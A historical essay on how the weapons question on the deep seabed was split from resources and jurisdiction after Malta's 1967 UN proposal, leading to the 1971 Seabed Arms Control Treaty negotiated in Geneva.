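# Separating seabed arms control from the law of the sea and the common heritage of mankind

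## What did Malta propose for the seabed in 1967?

In August 1967 Malta asked the United Nations for a treaty that would keep the deep seabed free of military use and develop its minerals for everyone's benefit, with poor countries first. Governments soon separated the two issues. A disarmament committee in Geneva took up the weapons issue, and the Seabed Arms Control Treaty was open for signature by February 1971. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal belt. A UN committee in New York continued to handle the minerals and the dispute over who owned which stretch of seabed, and its work fed into the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982. The drafters of the arms treaty did not wait for that dispute to be settled. They added a disclaimer clause stating that nothing in the treaty supports or prejudices any party's position on the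 law of the sea.

### The sea and its bed in law

In 1967 the main treaties on the law of the sea were four conventions produced by a conference in Geneva in 1958. They divided the sea into zones measured from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. Seaward of the baseline is the territorial sea, where the coastal state is sovereign over the water, the air above and the bed beneath. Beyond that are the high seas, which no state owns and where all may sail, fish and lay cables.

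The conventions did not say how wide the territorial sea was. Governments failed to agree on a figure in 1958 and again at a second conference in 1960. France's delegate, Palewski, still thought the conventions had settled an upper limit. They had set a twelve-mile limit for the contiguous zone, a strip next to the territorial sea where the coastal state may police matters such as customs, and he took this to rule out any wider territorial sea. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1526th Meeting* (1967) records his reasoning and his admission that some states considered the question open. El Salvador's constitution extended the national territory 200 miles out to sea, and the country's delegate refused to discuss the point in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1543rd Meeting* (1967).

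Different legal rules applied to the seabed and the water above it. In geology, the continental shelf is the gently sloping, submerged edge of a continent. It usually gives way to a steeper slope at a depth of 130 to 150 metres, and its width ranges from less than a mile to 800 miles. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed American jurisdiction over the resources of the shelf next to the United States, reasoning that the shelf was an extension of the land. Other states made their own claims, some much larger. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf then gave coastal states sovereign rights over the seabed adjacent to their coasts out to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that limit, to where the depth "admits of the exploitation of the natural resources".

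Those last words are the exploitability test. The legal shelf reaches as far down as machines can work, so every better drill or dredge can move its boundary outwards. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, set out the rival readings in the speech printed in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). Lawyers who opposed an unlimited shelf relied on the word "adjacent", arguing that the middle of an ocean is not adjacent to any coast. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese professor, read the text literally and concluded that all the world's submerged land already belonged to some continental shelf, with borders midway between opposite coasts. On that reading, whoever governed Clipperton, Guam or St Helena had rights over a vast area of ocean floor.

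American practice was consistent with Oda's view. In a legal memorandum, the Department of the Interior held that the government's leasing power extended "as far seaward as technological ability can cope with the water depth", and the United States had already leased tracts several hundred fathoms down. In 1964 the states around the North Sea had divided its bed among themselves, largely disregarding the deep trench that separates Norway from its neighbours' geological shelf. The convention barred requests for revision before 1969.

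### Two forums

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee for political and security questions. Every UN member has a seat and a vote in it, and it sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly. The Geneva disarmament committee was much smaller and negotiated the texts of treaties. It began as the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, with the United States and the Soviet Union as co-chairmen, and became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament when it grew in August 1969. Malta could put an item before the First Committee but had no seat on the Geneva committee.

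*Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a short history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the dates of the weapons talks. The dates for the other track come mostly from the writer Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to *The Common Heritage* (1975), a volume of Ambassador Pardo's speeches. The December 1969 entry comes from a United Nations press release, *First Committee Adopts Four Draft Resolutions on Peaceful Uses of the Sea-Bed* (1969).

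| Date | Resources and jurisdiction | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1967 | Malta requests one agenda item on both subjects | Same request |
| 1 November 1967 | Pardo presents the item to the First Committee | Same speech |
| 18 December 1967 | Resolution 2340 creates an ad hoc Seabed Committee of 35 states | Same resolution |
| December 1968 | The Seabed Committee becomes a standing body of 42 states | |
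| 18 March 1969 | | Soviet draft: no military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles |
| 22 May 1969 | | US draft: no weapons of mass destruction beyond 3 miles |
| 7 October 1969 | | Joint US–Soviet draft |
| 2 December 1969 | The First Committee adopts four resolutions, one of them sounding out states on a law-of-the-sea conference | |
| December 1970 | The Assembly declares the deep seabed a common heritage and calls a conference for 1973 | The Assembly approves the treaty, 104 to 2 with two abstentions |
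| 11 February 1971 | | The treaty opens for signature |
| August 1971 | Malta submits a draft treaty on the whole of ocean space | |

### The request of August 1967

Malta had been independent for three years and was, by Borgese's count, the second-smallest member of the United Nations. Pardo, its first ambassador to the UN, had spent most of his career as a UN official. He had already proposed one arms control measure, a 1966 resolution on the weapons trade, which lost by two votes.

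The Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations started the debate with its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967), which came with a memorandum of barely two pages. The memorandum first observes that the seabed outside territorial waters and continental shelves was the only part of the planet that no state had appropriated, because nobody had been able to reach it. Technology was about to change that. Malta feared that advanced countries would compete to take the ocean floor for national use. In a single sentence, the memorandum describes both expected results, fixed military installations on the bottom and the depletion for national advantage of resources that could have benefited the world.

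Malta wanted the United Nations to declare the seabed "a common heritage of mankind" and to start drafting a treaty at once. The treaty would forbid any state to appropriate the seabed beyond present national jurisdiction and would require exploration there to respect the UN Charter. Exploitation would have to safeguard the interests of mankind, with the net proceeds going primarily to the development of poor countries. The area would be reserved permanently for peaceful purposes. An international agency would hold jurisdiction over it as a trustee for all countries, control all activities there, and ensure that they conformed to the treaty.

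The phrase "common heritage" was already in use. World Peace Through Law, a lawyers' conference, had applied it to the high seas in a July 1967 resolution that also asked the UN General Assembly to proclaim UN control over the seabed beyond the continental shelf. In the wording Pardo later read out, the resolution dealt with resources and jurisdiction, and Malta's proposal added the question of military use.

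Borgese says that Pardo already thought of the ocean as a unit, water and bed together, but confined his agenda item to the seabed for tactical reasons. Members of several delegations had told him privately that the great powers would keep a proposal to remake the whole law of the sea off the agenda. Even the narrower item had lost some of its force before the debate opened. Malta had asked for a "Declaration and treaty", but the item that reached the First Committee called for an "Examination of the question".

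### Technology and nodules

Pardo spoke all morning on 1 November 1967 and continued after lunch. He spent much of the morning on machinery because his case depended on timing. He argued that states would soon be able to work on the deep seabed and would claim it once they could.

Some of Pardo's evidence was solid. Companies already held leases to mine phosphorite at depths of more than 1,000 metres, up to 50 miles from the nearest coast. American government spending on oceanography had risen from $29 million to nearly $500 million in ten years. Divers had lived for up to a month at depths of nearly 100 metres. The forecasts were less reliable. Pardo cited an engineer, Dr Craven, who expected cheap deep-sea vehicles within a decade, and an American admiral who expected colonies of "aquanauts" at 1,500 feet by 1975. He also thought fish farms with dolphins herding the fish were no longer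 science fiction. The colonies never materialised, but his legal concern could still hold without them, because the exploitability test depended only on whether somebody could extract something at a given depth.

The wealth he dwelt on longest lay in manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal oxide up to 25 centimetres across that appeared to cover about a fifth of the Pacific floor. He took his figures from John Mero's book *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* (1965). These are four of the metals on the list that he read to the committee, for the Pacific alone, in the UN General Assembly's record:

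| Metal | Amount in nodules (billion tons) | Years of supply at the 1960 rate of consumption | Years of supply from known land reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 | 150,000 | 100 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 | 200,000 | 40 |
| Copper | 7.9 | 6,000 | 40 |

Pardo's figures look less reliable today than they must have sounded at the time. The estimates of total Pacific tonnage that Mero quoted varied nineteenfold, from 90 billion tons to 1,700 billion. Pardo presented his calculation as conservative, but its 358 billion tons of manganese alone weigh about four times as much as all the nodules in the lowest estimate, so it must rest on a figure well up the range. If it rests on the highest, the lowest would give about 300 years of copper instead of 6,000. That is still more than the 40 years' supply on land, but it counts all the metal on the seabed, whether or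 not anyone could raise it at a profit.

Mero was also hopeful about profit. He estimated that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100. El Salvador's delegate said in December that some people were calling the estimates over-optimistic, though he thought they might turn out too low. In March 1970 Pardo pointed out that nobody had yet exploited the nodules commercially, and commercial mining did not begin within the decade he had allowed for it in 1967.

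He also concluded from the same figures that unrestricted national mining would hold down the price of metals on which a number of exporting countries depended. According to Mero, an operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States consumed would also produce three times the country's annual consumption of manganese and twice its consumption of cobalt. Lower prices would hurt the exporting countries even if they had never hoped to mine the seabed themselves.

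### The scramble for territory

Pardo insisted that the seabed was land, and that international law had long let states acquire land by occupation. A state must possess and administer the territory, but the more remote the place, the less control it has to show. He reminded the committee that European powers in nineteenth-century Africa had held strips of coast and claimed the interior behind them. The ocean floor is so remote that a state would need to show very little control there. The 1958 convention made it even easier for coastal states, which did not have to occupy their continental shelves at all.

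Pardo said that developing countries with an ocean coast were under an "utter illusion" if they expected to gain from a general division of the seabed. He did not believe that an advanced country would leave a rich deposit alone just because it lay under the theoretical jurisdiction of a state unable to mine it. Landlocked countries would get nothing. He also said that the international community could not reverse such a division once it had happened.

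### The military danger

Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, said he would have preferred to avoid the sensitive subject of weapons, but that security would influence governments' attitudes whether he mentioned it or not, and might determine them.

Missiles with several warheads were making land-based silos vulnerable, so the great powers had a reason to move their forces into the sea. Missile submarines already carried part of the deterrent and relied on being hard to find, but tracking devices on the ocean floor could expose them. Pardo also imagined anti-missile systems on the undersea mountain ranges, where they could strike incoming missiles before the warheads separated, and mobile launchers moving slowly near the bottom. Two weeks earlier, *U.S. News & World Report* had written about an idea similar to the mobile launchers, in which nuclear missiles would be sunk in capsules off enemy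 coasts and fired by remote control.

Pardo acknowledged that this was conjecture. His account of what would follow the first deployment is more persuasive, because it does not depend on any particular weapon. More than one country had the technology, so a rival would respond, and countries would race for the strategically useful parts of the seabed. Countermeasures would harm other users of the sea. For instance, flooding an area with noise to jam listening devices would also make fishing sonar almost useless and navigation near the bottom dangerous. Pardo told the major powers that seeking a temporary advantage in this way was futile, and that a credible international assurance of peaceful use would serve their defence better. He cited outer space as the precedent. The Outer Space Treaty, concluded that same year, had combined limits on weapons with a ban on national appropriation.

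### Why he treated it as one problem

In Pardo's argument, weapons, jurisdiction and wealth each lead to the others, and the military link is the strongest. An installation on the seabed needs protection from spying and interference, so its owner would close off the surrounding water. He quoted an unnamed expert who expected his country to "carve out rather large chunks of the ocean" and deny them to everyone else. A state that placed a weapon on the seabed would therefore come to claim the territory around it, and then the high seas above. Pardo suggested that a government might justify this legally by arguing that a state controls the air over its land, that the sea is the atmosphere of the ocean floor, and that whoever owns the floor may therefore control the sea.

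Security also hindered any agreement on limits to the shelf. He said governments would hardly accept a narrow reading of their rights "when their defence needs are directly involved". This was the closest he came in the morning's speech to explaining why nobody could settle the resource question by itself. In his closing summary, he predicted that the chance of dominance through control of the seabed would drive states to extend their jurisdiction "even more than the search for wealth".

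The technology also made military and civilian uses hard to separate. The same tracking devices could follow fish or submarines, and builders were making deep-diving vessels for science, tourism, rescue and war. Anyone supervising the military uses would have to monitor the civilian ones too. This partly explains why Malta wanted one agency with authority over all activities on the seabed.

France made the opposite argument. Palewski told the committee on 13 November that Malta's item raised two problems, peaceful use and the exploitation of resources, and that the first "raises the whole question of arms control". But he added, according to the UN General Assembly's record, that one would have to deal with the gaps in the law of the sea before saying where the rule of peaceful use applied. If he was right, no arms treaty could come before a maritime settlement. The 1971 treaty avoided this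 problem by drawing a 12-mile line for its own purposes.

The United Nations' later summary of the debate, *The problem of the prevention of an arms race on the sea-bed*, still links arms control to the other issues, describing the Assembly's main concern as an international regime for the seabed that would share the resources, protect the marine environment and keep military uses out. Later recollections of the speech are narrower. Odunton (2012), then head of the International Seabed Authority, the body now responsible for deep-sea minerals, did not include weapons among the two major issues he credited Pardo with emphasising, which were the seabed's resources and the common heritage with its special agency.

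### The agency

In the afternoon Pardo described the institution he wanted, in a passage Borgese quotes in her introduction to his papers. His long-term objective was a special agency that would assume jurisdiction "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries", with wide powers to regulate and control all activities on or under the oceans and the ocean floor. The agency proposed in the August memorandum would have covered only the seabed, but this one would also cover the water.

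He did not expect to get this quickly. The Assembly would first declare the seabed and its resources a common heritage and work out principles for activities there. A treaty would then fix the limits of the international area and set up the agency. Meanwhile he wanted a moratorium, which the Assembly adopted in 1969. Borgese reports that he was content with a simple limit, either at a depth of 200 metres or 12 miles from the coast. Either would have ended the exploitability test and the claims that governments were building on it.

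### First reactions

Pardo opened his speech by reading out questions that a member of the US House of Representatives had asked about the proposal. The congressman wanted to know why the Maltese ambassador had made this "premature proposal", who had put his government up to it, and why there was a rush. He also wondered whether Malta was a sounding board for the British. Pardo replied that his government had formed the proposal without advice from any other country, and that an island in the middle of the Mediterranean hardly needed prompting to take an interest in the sea.

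The congressman thought existing law was reasonable and that new legal barriers would put off investors before anyone had developed the means to work at depth. He was closer to the truth than Pardo about the timing of nodule mining. His argument was weaker for the continental shelf, where existing law was itself pushing claims outwards, with the Interior Department's help.

Almost every delegate in the First Committee praised the initiative, but many also named things it must not affect. Chile's delegate said that when the Assembly's General Committee discussed whether to include the item, its Latin American members had questioned Pardo about the item's scope. They wanted confirmation that it concerned only the area beyond national jurisdictions, and his answers had satisfied them. Nigeria shared Malta's fear of competitive appropriation but worried that a new body would duplicate existing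 work. France wanted above all to uphold the freedom of the high seas, and it also wanted a preparatory group to study the problems. Argentina, whose continental shelf extended past 250 miles in places, urged caution on legal principles.

The chairman, Ismail Fahmy of the United Arab Republic, formed a working group that included the United States and the Soviet Union and was open to any other delegation. According to the UN General Assembly's record of 7 December, Japan's delegate said that the group had found it hard to reach a compromise and that some vagueness had been inevitable. The same record includes a statement by Iceland about the draft resolution's references to the item's title, which contained the phrase "present national jurisdiction". Iceland did not want to endorse any state's present limits or give up its own future ones. It voted in favour because of an understanding, reached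 in the working group and announced by Belgium, that referring to the title did not prejudge any state's present or future claims. Delegates were therefore using a disclaimer to get past the boundary dispute before anyone had drafted an arms treaty.

### What resolution 2340 kept

The Assembly adopted resolution 2340 (XXII) on 18 December 1967 by 99 votes to none. Arthur Goldberg spoke for the United States just before the vote. In the UN General Assembly's *1639th Plenary Meeting* (1967), he opposed any race "to grab and hold" the lands under the high seas and called the deep ocean floor the legacy of all human beings. He also said there was general agreement that the work should proceed by consensus, which would let the maritime powers block later decisions. Pardo called the resolution a sound beginning and reminded the Assembly that it still had to formulate principles and negotiate a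 treaty.

The UN General Assembly's *Examination of the question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes* kept both parts of Malta's subject, peaceful purposes and resources, together in its title. The preamble notes that technology was opening the seabed to scientific, economic and military uses. It recognises a "common interest of mankind" in the ocean floor and says that exploration and use should benefit everyone. The resolution created only one institution, an ad hoc Seabed Committee of 35 states, including Malta, and gave it a year to prepare a study. Paraguay and Nepal voted for the resolution but complained that the committee had no seat for a landlocked developing country.

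The resolution dropped nearly everything in Malta's proposal that would have had legal force. It replaced "common heritage" with "common interest", a phrase that neither creates title nor forbids claims. It contains no ban on appropriation, no moratorium and no promise of revenue for poor countries, and it doesn't mention a treaty or an agency. Exclusively peaceful use appears only in the wording of an agenda item, which creates no obligation. The preamble refers to the existing provisions and practice of the law of the sea, and so left in place the convention that Pardo had spent much of his morning attacking.

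The new committee's instructions contained even less about weapons. It was to survey existing activities and agreements, suggest practical means of cooperation, and give an account of the "scientific, technical, economic, legal and other aspects" of the item, where military questions could fit only under "other". The resolution called for help from the UN bodies concerned with oceanography, shipping, food, weather, health and atomic energy, but did not mention the Geneva disarmament committee.

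## How did weapons go to Geneva while resources stayed in New York?

Resolution 2340 left weapons and resources with a single committee in New York, and governments took almost two years to separate them. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union got the weapons question onto the agenda of the Geneva disarmament committee in the summer of 1968, and in December the General Assembly allowed for this in one ambiguous paragraph. No vote ever transferred the question. By October 1969 the two superpowers had a joint draft treaty in Geneva, while the Seabed Committee in New York had not yet agreed on a set of principles.

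### The first moves, 1966 to 1967

American officials were arguing about weapons on the seabed before Malta raised the subject. In 1966 the State Department proposed demilitarising the seabed, but the Defense Department objected because it needed to keep submarine-detection devices there. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US government's office for such negotiations, then drafted a narrower ban on only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. According to the agency's internal history of the Johnson years, now public, this proposal also ran into legal, military and verification problems (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 2025). The United States therefore had no position on seabed weapons when Pardo spoke in November 1967, although it could still vote for a committee to study the seabed.

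In 1967 Britain suggested at the United Nations that the Geneva committee take up seabed arms control, according to a written answer to the House of Commons by Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, in February 1969 (Hansard, 1969). The answer gives no reasons, but the suggestion was routine. That same autumn the Assembly urged the Geneva committee to examine a Soviet draft convention against the use of nuclear weapons. Malta itself drafted a resolution, later withdrawn, that would have sent chemical and bacteriological weapons to the committee. It is therefore odd that resolution 2340 did not mention the committee.

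The Geneva committee's American and Soviet co-chairmen were then stuck on the inspection article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other delegations resented being kept there with nothing to negotiate. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the co-chairmen left the members' papers out of their December report to prevent "a premature General Assembly debate". The two governments were already used to keeping the Assembly from debating a text while they worked on it.

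### Washington needs a proposal

On 20 March 1968 the Soviet ambassador, Yakov Malik, raised the demilitarisation of the seabed in the ad hoc Seabed Committee. The Americans had no counterproposal. On 14 May the Committee of Principals, a group of senior officials who advised the president on arms control, met to discuss the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's narrower ban. The State Department's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968) shows that the officials were far apart.

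Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked why the deep ocean should not be off limits to nuclear weapons, as Antarctica and outer space already were. Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze replied that the Soviet Union had more land and the United States had better access to the sea, so the sea was a better place for American weapons than for Soviet ones. General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named four systems under consideration, none of which was in the five-year development programme. They included a vehicle called the Turtle that would crawl or sit on the bottom and a scheme for putting missiles in tunnels under the seabed.

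William Foster, the agency's director, argued that many countries at the UN wanted complete demilitarisation and that the best defence against their proposals was a good American one. When Rusk asked whether the Soviets knew about SOSUS, the American network of underwater listening devices, Admiral Taylor told him they did. Rusk expected a standoff between an American ban on weapons of mass destruction and a Soviet ban on everything military. According to the record, nobody proposed moving the question to Geneva. The officials wanted something to say in New York by 17 June, when the ad hoc committee would meet again.

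The Defense Department conceded little. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*, Nitze (1968) advised Foster on 7 June not to take any definite position yet. He enclosed a memorandum for the president from his superior, Clark Clifford. In it, the department accepted that the agency's ban would not affect any weapon in current or projected plans. But it disputed the claims that the treaty would be safe from use as a cover for "legal" spying and that a seabed arms agreement would have no effect on the legal regimes then taking shape for other uses of the seabed. The Joint Chiefs saw "a potential for grave harm".

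Geneva first appears in the American papers a few days later, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)*. Katzenbach told Nitze that the basic issue was how to avoid "a bloody nose" in New York, where Malik was about to press for complete demilitarisation. If the United States offered nothing, he warned, the Soviet tactic might isolate it, and the ad hoc committee might adopt the Soviet proposal "or something like it". He added that the Defense Department would like that outcome much less than the proposal he was attaching, which offered serious discussions, in "an international forum such as" the Geneva committee, about banning weapons of mass destruction.

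This memorandum treats the choice of forum almost as an aside. Katzenbach was arguing for having a proposal at all, because he feared the political effect of an Assembly resolution in favour of demilitarisation. The ad hoc committee could only report to the Assembly, and a resolution there would not have bound the United States, but it would have put a large majority on record as supporting a ban that the American navy could not accept.

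### The Geneva agenda, summer 1968

The Soviet Union formally proposed demilitarising the seabed in the ad hoc committee on 20 June 1968 and raised the issue again in a disarmament memorandum of 1 July. On 16 July President Johnson sent the Geneva committee a message asking it to take up the question "with a view to defining those factors vital to" a workable agreement on weapons of mass destruction, rather than to negotiate a ban.

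That phrase was deliberately cautious. Nitze later repeated the president's formula to Rusk in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*, and said that his department had agreed to it because a study of this kind would not put national security "in undue jeopardy". The departments could therefore agree on Geneva as the forum before the administration had decided whether it wanted a ban at all.

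Britain had meanwhile put the subject to the Geneva committee, and Mulley said that the Americans and the Soviets had both supported it. When the session ended in late August, the seabed was on the provisional agenda for the next one. The Americans treated it mainly as a matter of nuclear arms control and the Soviets as a matter of demilitarisation, so the committee listed it under "Other Collateral Measures", which committed nobody to either view. This account comes from an American study of March 1969 that Gerard Smith, who had by then succeeded Foster, sent to Henry Kissinger at the White House (Smith, 1969, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*).

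On 23 August the American delegate gave the ad hoc committee a legal argument for moving the weapons question to Geneva. The United States was willing for the Assembly to declare that the deep ocean floor should be used exclusively for peaceful purposes. But he said that "peaceful purposes" does not rule out military activities in general, so any specific limit on them would need a detailed arms control agreement, which should be sought in Geneva. If "peaceful" means something like "not aggressive", the United Nations could adopt the principle while the American navy went on using the seabed and every country kept its listening devices there. If it means "not military", a committee with a mandate to study peaceful uses is already dealing with disarmament.

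### Who wanted New York to keep the weapons question?

When the First Committee took up the ad hoc committee's report that autumn, the main draft resolution came from Belgium and had 52 sponsors by 4 November. It would set up a standing committee, whose tasks would include further study of how to reserve the area for peaceful purposes. Delegates disagreed about how much that task should involve.

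Sweden made the fullest case for keeping the military question in New York as well. Its delegate, Åström, said in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1596th Meeting* (1968) that the seabed was, for the present, "first and foremost" a political, military and legal problem, and that economic cooperation should not overshadow this. He added that technology was moving fast and that cooperation in exploring the seabed would probably speed it up. He saw no real conflict between the two forums. The new committee should define all aspects of the problem, including the military ones, and make concrete suggestions on them. At the same time, the Geneva committee would concentrate on the military side and try to reach a quick agreement among its members. The Assembly would receive both reports and coordinate them.

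Sweden also wanted a broad ban. Åström argued that conventional explosives on the seabed could be as harmful to merchant ships as nuclear ones, and that military observation posts might damage political relations as much as weapons would. His government was concerned about the area covered because the Baltic and the North Sea, both next to Sweden, lie entirely over continental shelf. A ban that began where national jurisdiction ended would have excluded them. He suggested that if states could not agree on territorial waters, they might agree on a line at a fixed distance from the coast, as the 1971 treaty eventually did. For inspection, he preferred the approach of the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers go anywhere at any time, to that of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires advance notice.

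Sweden sat on the Geneva committee but was not among the 42 members the First Committee named to the new body in December, so it could not follow its own plan in both Geneva and New York.

Belgium wanted the new committee in New York to have a smaller role. Its delegate, Schuurmans, said it stood to reason that the experts of the Geneva committee should consider the question and draw up an agreement. He said the new committee would need to know about their work and would then recommend political decisions to the Assembly. Romania supported sending the disarmament aspects to the Geneva committee because it was the body that negotiated disarmament, and did not mention any military task for the new committee. None of the three suggested excluding the Geneva committee.

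### The Soviet amendment

The Soviet delegate, Mendelevich, had another worry about using two bodies. On 11 November he told the First Committee that he would not have spoken at such length if only the Geneva committee were going to examine the military question. His government had given Geneva its proposals and expected experts to discuss them there. The draft resolution would have the new committee study the same question for a different area, which he said would create "a double standard".

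In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1605th Meeting* (1968), Mendelevich used Pardo's complaint about the exploitability test for another purpose. The draft referred to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. He argued that a ban starting there would exempt the continental shelf, although the 1958 convention gave coastal states rights only over the shelf's resources, not over military matters. Because of the exploitability test, the exempt area would always include whatever part of the seabed people could reach, and the ban would apply only where nobody could build anything. He said this was more than a loophole and would wreck the whole undertaking. He asked the First Committee to replace the words "this area" with "the sea-bed and the ocean floor beyond the limits of territorial waters".

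The argument about geography is sound, and Sweden had made much the same point a week earlier. The political part of the speech is weaker. Mendelevich said that only states planning aggression could object to the change, but some delegates had already objected because the agenda item's title referred to national jurisdiction. He dismissed this as a formality, but it mattered to states with large claims because a reference to territorial waters would have raised the dispute about how wide those waters were.

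Developing countries were taking a contentious issue out of the same draft. Kuwait, Niger, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela wanted to add the question of international machinery for exploiting the seabed, which would be similar to the agency Malta had proposed. The sponsors had negotiated the draft with the socialist states through long and difficult talks. Other developing countries feared that the addition would upset the balance, so they moved it into a separate resolution that only asked the Secretary-General for a study. Panyarachun of Thailand, who introduced that resolution, hoped that delegations which disliked the idea would at least not oppose a procedural text.

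### Paragraph 3 of resolution 2467 A

The Assembly adopted resolution 2467 A on 21 December 1968 by 112 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained. The resolution instructs the new committee to study legal principles, the exploitation of resources, scientific research and the prevention of pollution. Paragraph 3 covers peaceful purposes separately, and its wording in the text printed by the UN General Assembly differs from both the Belgian draft and the Soviet amendment.

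| | Belgian draft, November 1968 | Soviet amendment | Final paragraph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the resolution | One item on the list of tasks | The same | A paragraph of its own |
| Seabed in question | Beyond national jurisdiction | Beyond territorial waters | No limit stated, but "within the context of the title of the item" |
| Effect on later limits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "without prejudice to the limits which may be agreed upon in this respect" |
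| Disarmament talks | To be taken into account | The same | The same |

The compromise gave each side some of the words it wanted. The sponsors kept their formula by referring to the item's title, which mentions the area beyond "present national jurisdiction". The Soviet Union did not get a reference to territorial waters, but the clause about limits prevented anyone from later citing the resolution against a ban that started closer to shore. Delegates had used the title in a similar way in 1967, when Iceland voted for resolution 2340 on the understanding that referring to the title prejudged no state's claims.

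Paragraph 3 kept the military question on the Seabed Committee's agenda in New York. It calls on the committee to study the question further, and paragraph 4 asks for recommendations to the Assembly on the subjects of paragraphs 2 and 3. The committee could therefore have recommended complete demilitarisation. The resolution does not name the Geneva committee or hand the question over to it. But the phrase "taking into account" implied that negotiations were taking place elsewhere, which made it easy for any member to say that the Seabed Committee should wait for the results. The American study of March 1969 went further, interpreting the resolution to mean that the boundary of an arms ban was expected to be discussed in Geneva.

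Membership mattered at least as much as the mandate. The Seabed Committee's 42 members included Malta, Chile, Peru, El Salvador, Iceland and Norway, none of which had a seat in Geneva. States concerned mainly with the extent of their own coastal waters could therefore speak about weapons in the Seabed Committee, but would see the treaty only when the Geneva committee reported to the General Assembly.

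### Two committees at work in 1969

Both bodies were due to meet in March 1969. The Nixon administration, two months in office, still had to decide whether the United States would negotiate in Geneva or only discuss "vital factors", as Johnson had asked. The study that Smith sent to Kissinger sets out the arguments for and against negotiating, and refers several times to the choice of forum.

The study states that the United States had "worked in the UN to transfer arms control aspects of seabed questions" to Geneva, and that other governments would now expect concrete suggestions there. If the Americans made none, the debate would continue and the Seabed Committee would "seize control of the issue under conditions less favorable to the US". This might also spoil the chances of agreement on the legal principles for the seabed that the United States wanted from the same committee. Smith and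 his colleagues called Geneva the forum that best served American interests.

They also thought the seabed would give the Geneva committee a suitable subject to work on and might reduce the pressure for a ban on all nuclear tests, which Washington was in no hurry to negotiate. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the committee's non-nuclear members were going to ask what the nuclear powers would give up in return, and many of them wanted a test ban. In a second *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, dated 12 March, Smith (1969) told Kissinger that the seabed was the only item on the Geneva agenda "that appears to be negotiable".

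The case against negotiating was substantial. A ban would deny the United States the use of wide areas of the seabed and give away its lead in marine engineering. Restrictions on the seabed might lead to restrictions on the water and air above it, and inspection might expose secret installations. The study also predicted that a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction would disappoint the states that wanted the seabed free of all military use, and that some coastal states would oppose any boundary to protect their claims.

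At a National Security Council meeting on 12 March, the agency got permission to take a "forthcoming posture" in Geneva, but not to negotiate a treaty. Six days later the Soviet Union presented its draft.

In April the White House staff reviewed the question again. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* told Kissinger that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to present an American draft before the Geneva session ended around 22 May. The Joint Chiefs opposed having a treaty, but their staff expected to lose and had prepared objections to four points of wording. Everyone seemed to agree that any draft should come quickly, to improve the American position in Geneva and "keep the UN Seabeds Committee from taking over the issue". The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), sent on 13 May, instructed the delegation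 to stress to allies that the draft had to be presented before the session ended, and that the text was an opening position which might change.

The two opening drafts produced the standoff that Rusk had predicted a year before. The Soviet draft of 18 March would have banned all military activities on the seabed beyond 12 miles, making listening devices and conventional mines as illegal there as nuclear missiles. The American draft of 22 May would have banned only weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed beyond 3 miles. The two sides reversed their usual Cold War positions on inspection. The Soviet Union proposed it, while the Joint Chiefs did not want any inspection clause and the American draft offered only a right of "observation".

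On 19 August the Soviet Union gave way on the main point. Its new draft dealt with nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and moved the wider aim to the preamble as a subject for further negotiation. The Geneva committee had planned to finish in late August but stayed in session, hoping for a joint text.

Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, urged a quick reply on 3 September. Nixon had told the Geneva committee in July that he wanted a treaty to show to the General Assembly that autumn. Smith also warned that the committee needed "evidence of success", or the "impatient and excluded majority" in the United Nations might challenge a body with limited membership and "US/Soviet control". The co-chairmen submitted their joint draft on 7 October.

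They had already made one concession to the excluded countries that August, when the Geneva committee changed its name and grew from 18 members to 26. About a hundred members of the United Nations still had no seat. In its report on the year, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained that the committee would become more representative of the world while remaining small enough to negotiate effectively.

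### Why Geneva?

Expertise helps to explain why countries such as Belgium accepted the move to Geneva, but not why the United States worked for it. Delegates in New York usually gave expertise as the reason, and the argument had some force. A committee that was also studying pollution and mineral markets was badly placed to decide whether a submarine resting on the seabed counts as a weapon fixed to it, or whether a launching platform without a missile breaks the ban. Yet expertise hardly appears in the American papers. None of the arguments for Geneva in Smith's study concerns the knowledge of the delegates there, and Nitze had complained in May 1968 that Washington itself had not thought the problem through.

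The need for speed explains the choice of Geneva better in 1969 than in 1968. In his 1968 message, Johnson asked only for a discussion of factors, and the Defense Department had accepted the message on that basis. A year later Smith was working to a deadline, and the co-chairmen went from the first Soviet draft to a joint one in less than seven months. The small forum must have helped, but so did the Soviet decision in August to drop full demilitarisation. There is no way to tell how long 42 states would have taken to reach the same bargain.

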